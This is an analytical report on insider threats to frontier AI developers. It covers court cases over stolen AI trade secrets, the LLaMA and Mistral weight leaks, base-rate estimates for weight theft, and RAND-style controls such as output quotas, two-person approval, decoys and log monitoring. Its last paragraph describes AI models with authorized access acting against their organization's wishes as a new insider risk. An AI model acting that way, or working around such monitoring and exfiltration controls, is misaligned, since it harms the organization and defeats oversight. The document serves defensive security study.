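The first indictment alleged the theft of more than 500 files. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, from February 2025, raised the figure to more than 1,000. According to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence came to over 2,000 pages. These pages described Google's own AI chips, its graphics-chip systems, a custom network card, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The list does not include model weights, so a rival with these documents would still have had to build the supercomputer and train a model on it.

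Ding's lawyer argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that being a bad employee is not a crime (Bloomberg Law, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). On January 29, 2026, the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, but upheld the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

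On September 1, a court sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The sentence also includes two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

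A count of economic espionage cases would have added Ding's in January 2026 and removed it in August, although nothing about the files had changed. He still belongs in a count of malicious insiders, unless his appeal succeeds, because he knowingly misused his access, whoever the customer was.

### xAI's accusations against Xuechen Li

The allegations against Xuechen Li are much less settled, because most of the evidence comes from his former employer. Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, and helped train its Grok model. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he had access to components across the company's technology stack. In the summer of 2025 he sold about $7 million of xAI shares. On July 25, the day he received the last of the money, he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. He resigned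 three days later to join OpenAI.

On his last day, August 1, Li signed a certificate that he had returned everything. xAI alleges that he had renamed and compressed the files before uploading them and had deleted his browser history and system logs. The company found the transfer on August 11, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect such copying. xAI says that a few days later, with his lawyer present, Li admitted in a handwritten statement that he had taken the files and covered it up, but that he then failed to provide the password for the most important account.

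If the allegations are true, xAI found the copying in 17 days, far sooner than Google did with Ding, but ten days after Li had left. A check of his finances would probably have shown several million dollars in cash and no debts. The company's policy was also to run background checks on staff with access to its data.

It is unclear exactly what Li is accused of taking. The complaint lists model weights among xAI's trade secrets, but describes the stolen material only in terms such as "cutting-edge AI technologies". Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of the "entire code base". Source code would show a competitor how xAI builds and trains Grok, but the competitor would also need the weights to have a working copy of the model.

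Li has said little publicly about the substance of the allegations. At a hearing on September 2, 2025, his lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a restraining order, but objected that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. Judge Rita Lin issued the order that day. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination, with a procedure for Fifth Amendment objections. It also barred him from working on generative AI at any competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. The order rests on preliminary evidence and does not decide whether Li stole anything. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

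xAI also sued OpenAI, after eight of its staff had left for the rival at around the same time. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's history of the case, describes allegations against two of them besides Li. The engineer Jimmy Fraiture allegedly copied source code to a personal device, and a senior finance executive allegedly took plans for expanding data centers. OpenAI replied that Fraiture had deleted the files before starting work there, that Li had never worked for it at all, and that Musk was using the courts to distract from xAI's failures.

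Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that Li and Fraiture had "transferred xAI's source code onto their personal devices" but that nothing indicated OpenAI had encouraged them, according to the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so her remark about the two engineers is not a finding of guilt. xAI tried again, and Lin dismissed the case for good in June, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In July, OpenAI asked for $1 million in legal fees, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026).

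These rulings went in OpenAI's favor but did not clear Li, whom xAI is suing separately. They also illustrate why judgments against the new employer would be a poor way to count dishonest staff, since the old employer could lose the case even if an engineer took everything. In California, the old employer must show that the new one acquired, disclosed or used a trade secret, not merely that a new hire possesses it. Beck Reed Riden point out that use is especially hard to prove in AI, because outsiders can rarely trace a model's abilities to a particular stolen file.

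### Leaks and sabotage that never reached a verdict

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. If so, many employers would call it a lapse of judgment or an ordinary part of research. Whether he counts as a malicious insider depends on whether he knew he was breaking the rules, and he and OpenAI disagree about that.

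Meta said in February 2025 that it had fired roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company, and that it expected to fire more. It did not suggest that any of them had taken model weights. The number is much larger than the one or two people who end up in court, and it is public only because Meta wanted to warn its other staff.

There are also two reports of sabotage. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It denied rumors that the damage ran to tens of millions of dollars, but then sued the intern for about $1.1 million. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions but did not name the person responsible.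 Outsiders could not check whether the change was unauthorized.

Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July 2026, according to Stanciuc. Even if Apple won, the case would not count as a betrayal of an AI developer, because any insider involved would have betrayed Apple.

### When weights did get out

The two best-known leaks of weights came from people outside the companies that developed the models. On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models. It gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case, under a noncommercial license. By March 3, somebody had posted a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, that let anyone download the files. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and continued sharing the models with researchers.

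Meta did not publicly name the person responsible, who may have been an approved researcher, and therefore an insider, or someone who got the files from one. The number of people with access is uncertain. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests, but that figure counts applications over several months, not approvals.

If Meta had approved 1,000 people by the end of the first week, they would have accumulated about 19 person-years of access, and one leak would make the yearly rate 1 in 19 per person. That rate can't be used as a forecast, because the period ends with the leak. But it illustrates how quickly a secret may leak once a thousand people have their own copies. The largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive.

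The second leak involved a model from Mistral, a French developer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded it as "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and people who tried it noticed that it behaved like Mistral's models. Within days Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The upload was a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. Mensch did not say how many customers, or how many of their employees, had the files. He seemed more amused than alarmed, and suggested on the download page that the uploader consider crediting Mistral.

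Both developers had sent complete copies of these weights to other organizations' computers, where they could no longer control or monitor copying. Customers of today's closed developers send prompts over the internet and receive answers, but never get the files. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which makes very large files slow to steal, and that it requires a second person's approval for access to the weights. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are therefore poor evidence about the staff of a company that keeps its weights in-house, though they are good evidence about what happens when many outsiders hold copies.

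| Case | What was taken or done | For whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–2023 | Chip designs and data center documents | Two Chinese startups, one his own | Theft proved, appeal pending; espionage counts overturned |
| Xuechen Li, xAI, 2025 | Source code | Unclear; had accepted a job at OpenAI | Alleged |
| Jimmy Fraiture, xAI, 2025 | Source code | Unclear; joined OpenAI | Alleged |
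| Finance executive, xAI, 2025 | Data center plans | Unclear; joined OpenAI | Alleged |
| Two researchers, OpenAI, 2024 | Internal information | Outside researchers, by one man's account | Alleged by employer |
| About 20 employees, Meta, 2025 | Confidential information | People outside the company | Alleged by employer |
| Intern, ByteDance, 2024 | Interference with model training | Nobody known | Alleged by employer |
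| Unnamed person, xAI, 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions | Nobody known | Alleged by employer |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | The public | Leak certain, culprit unknown |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model | The public | Leak confirmed by Mistral |

### A rate per staff-year

The denominator has to be estimated because AI developers have published few dated headcounts. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, when nearly all of them signed a letter calling on its board to resign. An engineer who left in the summer of 2025 said it had grown to more than 3,000. xAI grew from about 20 engineers in early 2024 to well over 1,000 staff in 2025. The averages below are rough guesses based on such figures and could easily be wrong by half.

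| Developer | Assumed average staff | Staff-years, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI laboratories | 4,500 | 22,500 |
| OpenAI | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Meta's AI teams | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| xAI, since 2023 | 750 | 3,000 |

The total is about 50,000 staff-years. No theft of closed frontier weights is known, so by the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate is about 1 in 17,000. But this total includes recruiters, lawyers and salespeople who could not copy the weights. If 40 percent of the staff-years belong to researchers and engineers, the bound is 1 in 6,700. If only a tenth belong to people who can reach the weights, it is 1 in 1,700. The next table compares these bounds with the rates from other ways of counting.

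| What is counted | Cases | Staff-years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of closed frontier weights, all staff | 0 | 50,000 | Below 1 in 17,000 |
| Theft of closed frontier weights, technical staff | 0 | 20,000 | Below 1 in 6,700 |
| Theft of closed frontier weights, staff with access to them | 0 | 5,000 | Below 1 in 1,700 |
| Alleged theft of any secrets, all five developers | 3 | 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
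| Alleged theft of any secrets, xAI only | 3 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Dismissal for leaking, all of Meta | About 20 | 74,000 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Proved theft of AI secrets, all of Google | 1 | 900,000 | 1 in 900,000 |

Ding appears only in the last row because he worked on Google's data centers, not in its AI laboratories. Adding him to the laboratories' numerator would require adding everyone with a similar job to the denominator, and that number isn't public. Using the whole workforce of more than 180,000 as the denominator understates the rate, since most of those people had no access to chip designs. The Meta row is based on the assumption that all the leaks happened within one year.

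The figure of 1 in 1,000 for xAI is the least trustworthy in the table. It covers a company picked because it had cases, the same selection error that affects the rate of 1 in 27,000 for FBI agents. All three cases are also unproved, and all three people left for the same competitor within one summer, so the cases are hardly independent. Even if they were independent, three cases in 50,000 staff-years would be consistent with a rate anywhere from 1 in 81,000 to 1 in 5,700.

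The absence of known thefts of model weights by technical staff is consistent with a wide range of theft rates. If staff stole weights at a rate of 1 in 65,000 a year, the low end of the range for deliberate theft or fraud discovered by ordinary employers, the chance of no case in 20,000 staff-years would be 74 percent. At 1 in 280,000, the high end of the plausible range for espionage by cleared Americans, it would be 93 percent. If most thefts would have become public, the record does count against a rate as high as 1 in 2,400, at which about eight would be expected.

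A single confirmed theft would change the estimate a great deal. If an examination of one engineer's personal accounts showed that the engineer had taken frontier weights, the known rate among technical staff would rise from zero to 1 in 20,000, with a 95 percent range from 1 in 790,000 to 1 in 3,600.

Publicity could bias the count in either direction. Prosecutors want AI cases, and the Justice Department promoted Ding's as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reporters cover disputes between AI companies that they would ignore between accounting software companies. xAI was also unusually willing to fight publicly with OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found. Another employer with a signed admission might have wiped the devices and let the engineer go quietly.

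Developers have reasons to keep quiet, too, since news of stolen weights would alarm investors, customers and governments. In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but the public did not learn of it until The New York Times reported it in July 2024. The hacker was an outsider, but a company that discovered a theft by an employee could also keep it secret. If only half of all thefts of weights by technical staff would have become public by now, the bound of 1 in 6,700 weakens to 1 in 3,300. If only a tenth would have, it weakens to 1 in 670.

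## How far these rates apply to AI researchers with access to weights

AI companies' record is too short to rule out anything but high rates of weight theft, so forecasters have to use the rate from a group with a longer history. About 1 in 2.8 million cleared Americans a year is known to have begun spying since 1990. That rate depends on how the government screens people, what tempts them, how hard foreign services pursue them, how easily they can take something, what punishment they fear and how often they get caught. The argument for applying it to AI researchers who can reach model weights is that they resemble cleared Americans in all these respects.

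Rates for cleared and trusted personnel apply to AI researchers with access to weights only if the two groups are alike, and they differ in most relevant respects. The same is true of rates from banks, shops and other ordinary employers. These rates can still be a starting point if someone can estimate how much each difference matters, but almost nobody has measured these effects, so much of what follows is conjecture.

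### Screening

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five levels of security, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the one before. At level 3, a developer runs background checks on all employees and screens people with access to the weights every six months. At level 4, those people are in a program like the one for staff who handle nuclear weapons, with some monitoring and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. These levels are benchmarks and don't show what any company does today. A private employer can check references and criminal records but cannot search the government's intelligence files.

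Weaker vetting alone would probably make the rate a few times higher, not hundreds of times higher. Candidates planted by foreign intelligence services could raise it further. RAND points out that a service can train people before it has picked a target, because many organizations select candidates by similar criteria. For example, a graduate with strong machine learning publications could apply to every leading AI developer in the same month.

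### Money, rivals and convictions

High pay should reduce the temptation to steal, though this is conjecture because nobody has compared betrayal rates at different levels of pay. A researcher with several million dollars in company shares has little use for the $50,000 that Aldrich Ames first wanted from Moscow, and would have a lot to lose by taking it. Researchers who have sold their shares have less to lose. The engineer whom xAI accuses of copying its files had just sold about $7 million worth of shares.

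AI researchers often move between rival companies, which probably raises the rate. A clearance holder who wants to sell secrets has to find a foreign buyer and commit a serious crime. An AI researcher can legally take a better-paid job with a competitor that wants much of what they know, which creates an obvious temptation to take files with them. Most of the known accusations at AI companies involve people who were changing jobs. How much this adds to the rate is again conjecture.

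Source code and training methods are more useful to rivals than weights, though, because they are easier to use undetected. If a company sold access to a stolen model, people might recognize it, as they did within days when someone uploaded Mistral's model under another name. Job moves should therefore increase the theft of code more than the theft of weights.

Strong convictions can tempt employees in a different way. RAND explains that recruiters can hide whom they work for and invent a cause to suit the employee. They might pose as transparency campaigners to someone who thinks the company is too secretive, or claim to be slowing AI down to someone who thinks it is moving too fast. An employee who would report an approach from a Russian officer might help what looks like a public-interest group. Some employees could also act on their beliefs without a recruiter. Someone who believes AI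 should be open to all has a reason to publish the weights, while someone who thinks the model is dangerous has a reason to leak documents or sabotage training but little reason to spread copies of the model.

Divided loyalties motivated 45 percent of the Americans who began spying since 1990, so beliefs can lead trusted people to betray an employer. That figure does not measure how many AI researchers hold such beliefs strongly enough to break the law for them.

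### Foreign services and families

A state can put far more effort into stealing a model than an ordinary thief can. RAND's framework defines a standard operation by a leading state as roughly 100 experienced people working for a year with up to $10 million. The most capable states can run more than 100 of these a year, according to the definitions reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study on protecting the methods behind AI models. These definitions describe what states can do, not how often they target AI companies. The 20 experts consulted for the later study consistently ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as the most important threat.

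Foreign intelligence services can also threaten an employee's relatives. RAND cites an accusation that Russia tried to make Ukrainian intelligence officers spy by threatening to kill their families, and reports that China has coerced exiles around the world. Only 3 percent of American spies since 1990 acted under coercion, but that figure may understate the danger at AI companies. Those spies were all American citizens, and clearance investigators treat close relatives under a hostile government as a risk. AI companies recruit worldwide and have less reason to exclude people with such relatives.

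An employee in this position is primarily a victim. A company that treats everyone with family in China as a suspect gives them a good reason to keep quiet about threats when it most needs to hear from them.

### Copying a terabyte

RAND estimates that frontier models are terabytes in size. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send over a gigabit connection, so size alone offers little protection. But a transfer that large is very hard to hide in ordinary network traffic, and a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights.

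One of RAND's options for level 3 gives each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte of output a month. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte at 16 bits per weight. A thief could compress it to 4 bits per weight and it would still perform decently. Taking out the resulting 250 gigabytes would take one researcher about 21 years. If only a quarter of the weights were worth having, as RAND thinks possible for some designs, it would still take more than five years. Fifty researchers working together could take the whole compressed model in five months, but a conspiracy of that size is not realistic.

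This protection exists only where developers have built it. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), give the user full access to the weights. A researcher with such access may find copying the weights no harder than copying any other large file.

Methods have no such protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some of the most valuable ones are compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call, and warn that a thief may need only one knowledgeable employee. Linwei Ding pasted Google's documents into a notes app. A rate for "stealing AI secrets" would therefore mostly measure theft of documents, code and ideas, and the rate for weights should be lower.

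### Punishment and discovery

US law allows life imprisonment for giving defense secrets to a foreign government, but no more than ten years for ordinary theft of trade secrets. Ding received one day less than a year. If likely sentences deter theft, they deter AI researchers less than cleared personnel, but people who expect to get away with it may not think about sentences at all.

The chance of getting caught probably matters more. RAND advises developers to tell employees that the company monitors their use of the weights, because knowing this deters misuse. It also suggests setting up decoys that raise an alarm when someone opens them, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. But many of the experts it interviewed thought decoys were ineffective.

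Colleagues can also help by noticing warning signs. RAND cites a Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking material, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. Small teams might notice more because everyone knows what everyone else is working on, but they might also report less because everyone is friends. No evidence settles which effect is larger.

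AI companies have better records of file access than a 1980s naval base had of photocopying. But they lack the sources inside foreign intelligence services that exposed about half of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage, so they would have to rely on the government to pass on a warning. Logs also help only if somebody checks them in time. xAI says it found its engineer's copying in 17 days, but even that would be long enough to give a set of weights to someone else.

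### What RAND says about cutting access

RAND's 2024 study drew on interviews with 32 experts, only two of whom specialized in insider threats. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. The study's security level 2 is meant to stop most opportunistic professional hackers. Protection against insiders begins at level 3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2.

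A central measure in RAND's proposals is to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights. At most 100 people could run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Everyone else would use the model through interfaces that do not reveal the weights. At least two people would have to approve changes to sensitive code.

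The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut access to the "low tens" of people, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. They disagreed partly because researchers who study a model's internals often want to run unplanned experiments on the whole model. Better interfaces would reduce this conflict by letting more people do their work without being able to copy the weights.

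It is harder to restrict access to methods than to weights, because engineers need to understand a method to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the risk generally rises with the number of employees and contractors who work with a method. They mainly recommend dividing the knowledge into compartments, so that no single person can learn all of it. At the lower security levels, this means sharing research only with the teams that need it. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and the company restricts foreign travel and requires staff to report relationships. Only level 5, which is meant to withstand the most determined states, calls for cleared staff or equivalent checks, and it may also require people to live on site.

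Former employees are a particular weakness. The experts rated attacks through them as feasible even for amateurs, whom the framework defines as one person with a budget of up to $1,000. Engineers still remember what they learned after the company cancels their accounts. This matters much less for weights, which are too large to memorize.

### Which insiders developers plan for

The developers' published standards differ in which insiders they cover. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for ASL-3, the third of its AI safety levels, shortly before first applying it to a model. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amended version excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

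Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines "sophisticated" by access, regardless of skill. The term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard covers other employees but excludes this group, whose members could most easily take the weights. One can defend the exclusion on the grounds that a company already has selfish reasons to keep the group small and trustworthy, and that the standard was mainly meant to keep weapons-related capabilities from terrorists and criminals. But a reader who saw "internal employees" on the list of threats could easily have expected the standard to cover this group too.

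Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. In it, the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but this does not commit it to stopping the insiders whom the ASL-3 standard excluded. The company also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behavior by people and AI systems. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry protect against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation on its own.

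In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks to its framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, says the new level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's level 2. This closes the most obvious gap in level 2. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company proceed below the recommended level if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, they could all keep a weak standard because the others did too.

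In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its main security document, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A commentary on an earlier version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had asked the company to say which attackers it did and did not plan to withstand. It also wished for a guarantee that even staff would find it very hard to download the weights. Such a guarantee would help outsiders estimate risk more than a general promise of strong security, because they could use it to judge how many people have the opportunity to steal the weights.

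### An estimate from two directions

An estimate can start from the espionage rate and adjust it upward, or start from the rate at ordinary employers and adjust it downward. Either way, the goal is to estimate the yearly rate at which people with access to weights knowingly try to take them, whether or not anyone finds out.

The espionage estimate starts with the known rate since 1990. The record supports adjusting that rate for Top Secret holders who had been given access to secrets, since they are the closest match for researchers with valuable access. The later adjustments are increasingly speculative.

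| Step | Multiplier (range) | Rate after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known spies, all cleared Americans | – | 1 in 2.8 million | Recorded cases |
| Only Top Secret holders in access | 2.8 | 1 in 1.0 million | Recorded cases |
| Add undiscovered spies | 4 (2 to 10) | 1 in 250,000 | Judgment, partly from wartime Soviet telegrams |
| Lighter vetting | 3 (2 to 5) | 1 in 83,000 | Judgment |
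| Rivals, foreign services and convictions | 3 (1 to 10) | 1 in 28,000 | Conjecture |
| Pay, shares and fear of logs | 0.5 (0.25 to 1) | 1 in 56,000 | Conjecture |

The multiplier of up to 10 for rivals, foreign services and convictions allows for the higher rates that heavily targeted agencies such as the FBI may have had, and for buyers that spies never had. Combining all the low values gives 1 in 1 million, and combining all the high values gives 1 in 2,000, but the four guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each range is 90 percent likely to contain the right value and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, from 1 in 280,000 to 1 in 11,000.

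The company estimate starts from the rate of deliberate theft or fraud that ordinary employers discover, which ranges from 1 in 65,000 to 1 in 2,400. The geometric mean of that range is about 1 in 12,500.

| Step | Multiplier (range) | Rate after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or fraud at ordinary employers | – | 1 in 12,500 | Surveys and arrests |
| Add undiscovered cases | 4 (2 to 10) | 1 in 3,100 | Borrowed from espionage |
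| Count only attempts to take weights | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.25) | 1 in 63,000 | Conjecture |
| Foreign interest, offset by pay and logs | 1 (0.25 to 4) | 1 in 63,000 | Conjecture |

The estimate depends mostly on the multiplier of 0.05, which reflects that ordinary insiders mostly take cash, customer lists and routine documents. The AI cases do little to narrow this multiplier. None of the four people accused of taking secrets from Google or xAI is known to have taken weights, but with only four people, the true share could still be as high as 53 percent. Replacing 0.05 with 0.2 would raise the estimate to about 1 in 16,000. Combining all the uncertainties in the same way gives a range for the company estimate of about 1 in 1 million to 1 in 3,800.

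The close agreement between the two estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both use the same correction for undiscovered cases and anyone choosing the multipliers can see what estimate they will produce. A rate of about 1 in 60,000 per staff-year is a reasonable working figure, though anything from 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 10,000 would be unsurprising. AI companies' clean record is little evidence for or against this figure. People with access to weights have accumulated roughly 5,000 staff-years, and at 1 in 60,000 there would be about a 92 percent chance of no attempts in that time.

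### From a yearly rate to a group

If *N* people have access for *t* years, and each tries to steal the weights at a yearly rate *r* independently of the others, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − e^(−*N* × *t* × *r*)

The table gives this chance over five years.

| Yearly rate | 100 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2.8 million | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
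| 1 in 60,000 | 0.8% | 8% | 57% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 39% | 99% |

The top row uses the known rate for all cleared Americans with no adjustment, so it is better read as a lower bound than as a forecast. The number of people with access matters as much as the rate. A company with 10,000 such people and a rate of 1 in 100,000 faces the same risk as one with 1,000 and a rate of 1 in 10,000. No vetting program is known to cut the rate tenfold, but a company might well be able to cut the number of people with access tenfold by giving most researchers an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights.

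Under RAND's caps, 20 people could make copies of the weights. At a rate of 1 in 60,000 per person per year, the chance of an attempt by any of them over five years would be about 0.2 percent.

### Attempts and completed thefts

The authorities intercepted 28 percent of the Americans who began spying since 1990 before they had passed anything. If the same share of weight thieves failed, 1,000 people with an annual rate of 1 in 60,000 would have about a 6 percent chance of at least one successful theft in five years, compared with an 8 percent chance of at least one attempt. If output limits and second approvals stopped nine attempts in ten, the chance of a success would fall to 0.8 percent. With those controls, 10,000 people could have access at about the same risk of losing the weights as 1,000 people without them.

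The espionage figure is only a loose guide, because some of the failed spies only ever dealt with undercover agents. A late arrest also prevents less harm when the target is model weights. A spy who passes documents for ten years adds to the harm each year, so an arrest in the third year prevents much of it. A thief needs to copy a finished model only once, and a later arrest may punish the thief and deter others but does not recover the copy.

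The share of thieves a company eventually catches is a poor measure of how well its controls protect model weights. A company that detects every theft a month later could still lose every model. Controls that block most copying would protect the weights much better, even if the company identified a smaller share of the thieves because it couldn't always tell an attempted theft from a clumsy experiment.

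### Why betrayals are not independent

The formula assumes that each person has an independent chance of stealing. That may be roughly right for people who decide on their own to steal, but it is wrong for people who are recruited. RAND says that human intelligence operations often begin by looking for people with access who are vulnerable or influential. Even if the average employee is not corruptible, a recruiter needs only one person who is, such as someone with gambling debts, a grudge or a brother who has been threatened.

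Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a foreign service mounts a serious recruiting campaign against a company within five years, and that half of such campaigns succeed. These numbers are invented for illustration. With 1,000 people who have access, at a rate of 1 in 60,000 per year, the campaign risk raises the total chance of at least one attempt from 8 to about 13 percent. With 100 people, it raises the chance from 0.8 to about 6 percent. Cutting the group from 1,000 to 100 therefore only about halves the risk, instead of reducing it by a factor of ten as it would without recruiting.

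That comparison is too pessimistic if a smaller group is also harder to recruit from. A company can get to know 100 people better than 1,000, and the most vulnerable of 100 is probably less vulnerable than the most vulnerable of 1,000. But the few who keep their access become more valuable targets, and the recruiter has fewer people to study. Cutting access almost certainly reduces risk, but a company should not count on risk falling in proportion to the cut.

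If thieves recruited their friends, the same number of thieves would commit fewer thefts. Among 1,000 people who each steal at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected number of thieves over five years is 0.5. If thieves always worked in pairs, the expected number of pairs would be 0.25, and the chance of at least one theft would fall from 39 to 22 percent. But each theft would be more dangerous, because an accomplice could give the second approval that a two-person rule requires.

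A company-wide crisis, such as a bitter dispute over safety, a collapse in the share price or a rival hiring away an entire team, can also raise the risk for many employees at once. Suppose the annual rate is 1 in 10,000 people during such a crisis and 1 in 200,000 otherwise. With 1,000 people, the five-year chance of an attempt is 39 percent if the crisis lasts throughout and 2.5 percent if there is none. If one company in ten has such a crisis, the average is about 6 percent, which is far too low for the companies in crisis and more than twice the risk at the others.

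AI systems with access to sensitive files fall outside all these calculations. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum led by the AI safety group Apollo Research, argues that AI models working inside government agencies are insiders, because they have authorized access and can act against their organization's wishes. Most existing rules do not cover these systems because they define an insider as a person. The evidence comes largely from adversarial tests, which do not show how often models would act against their organization's wishes at work. Human rates cannot supply that number. Copies of one model also cannot be treated as independent employees, because a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them.
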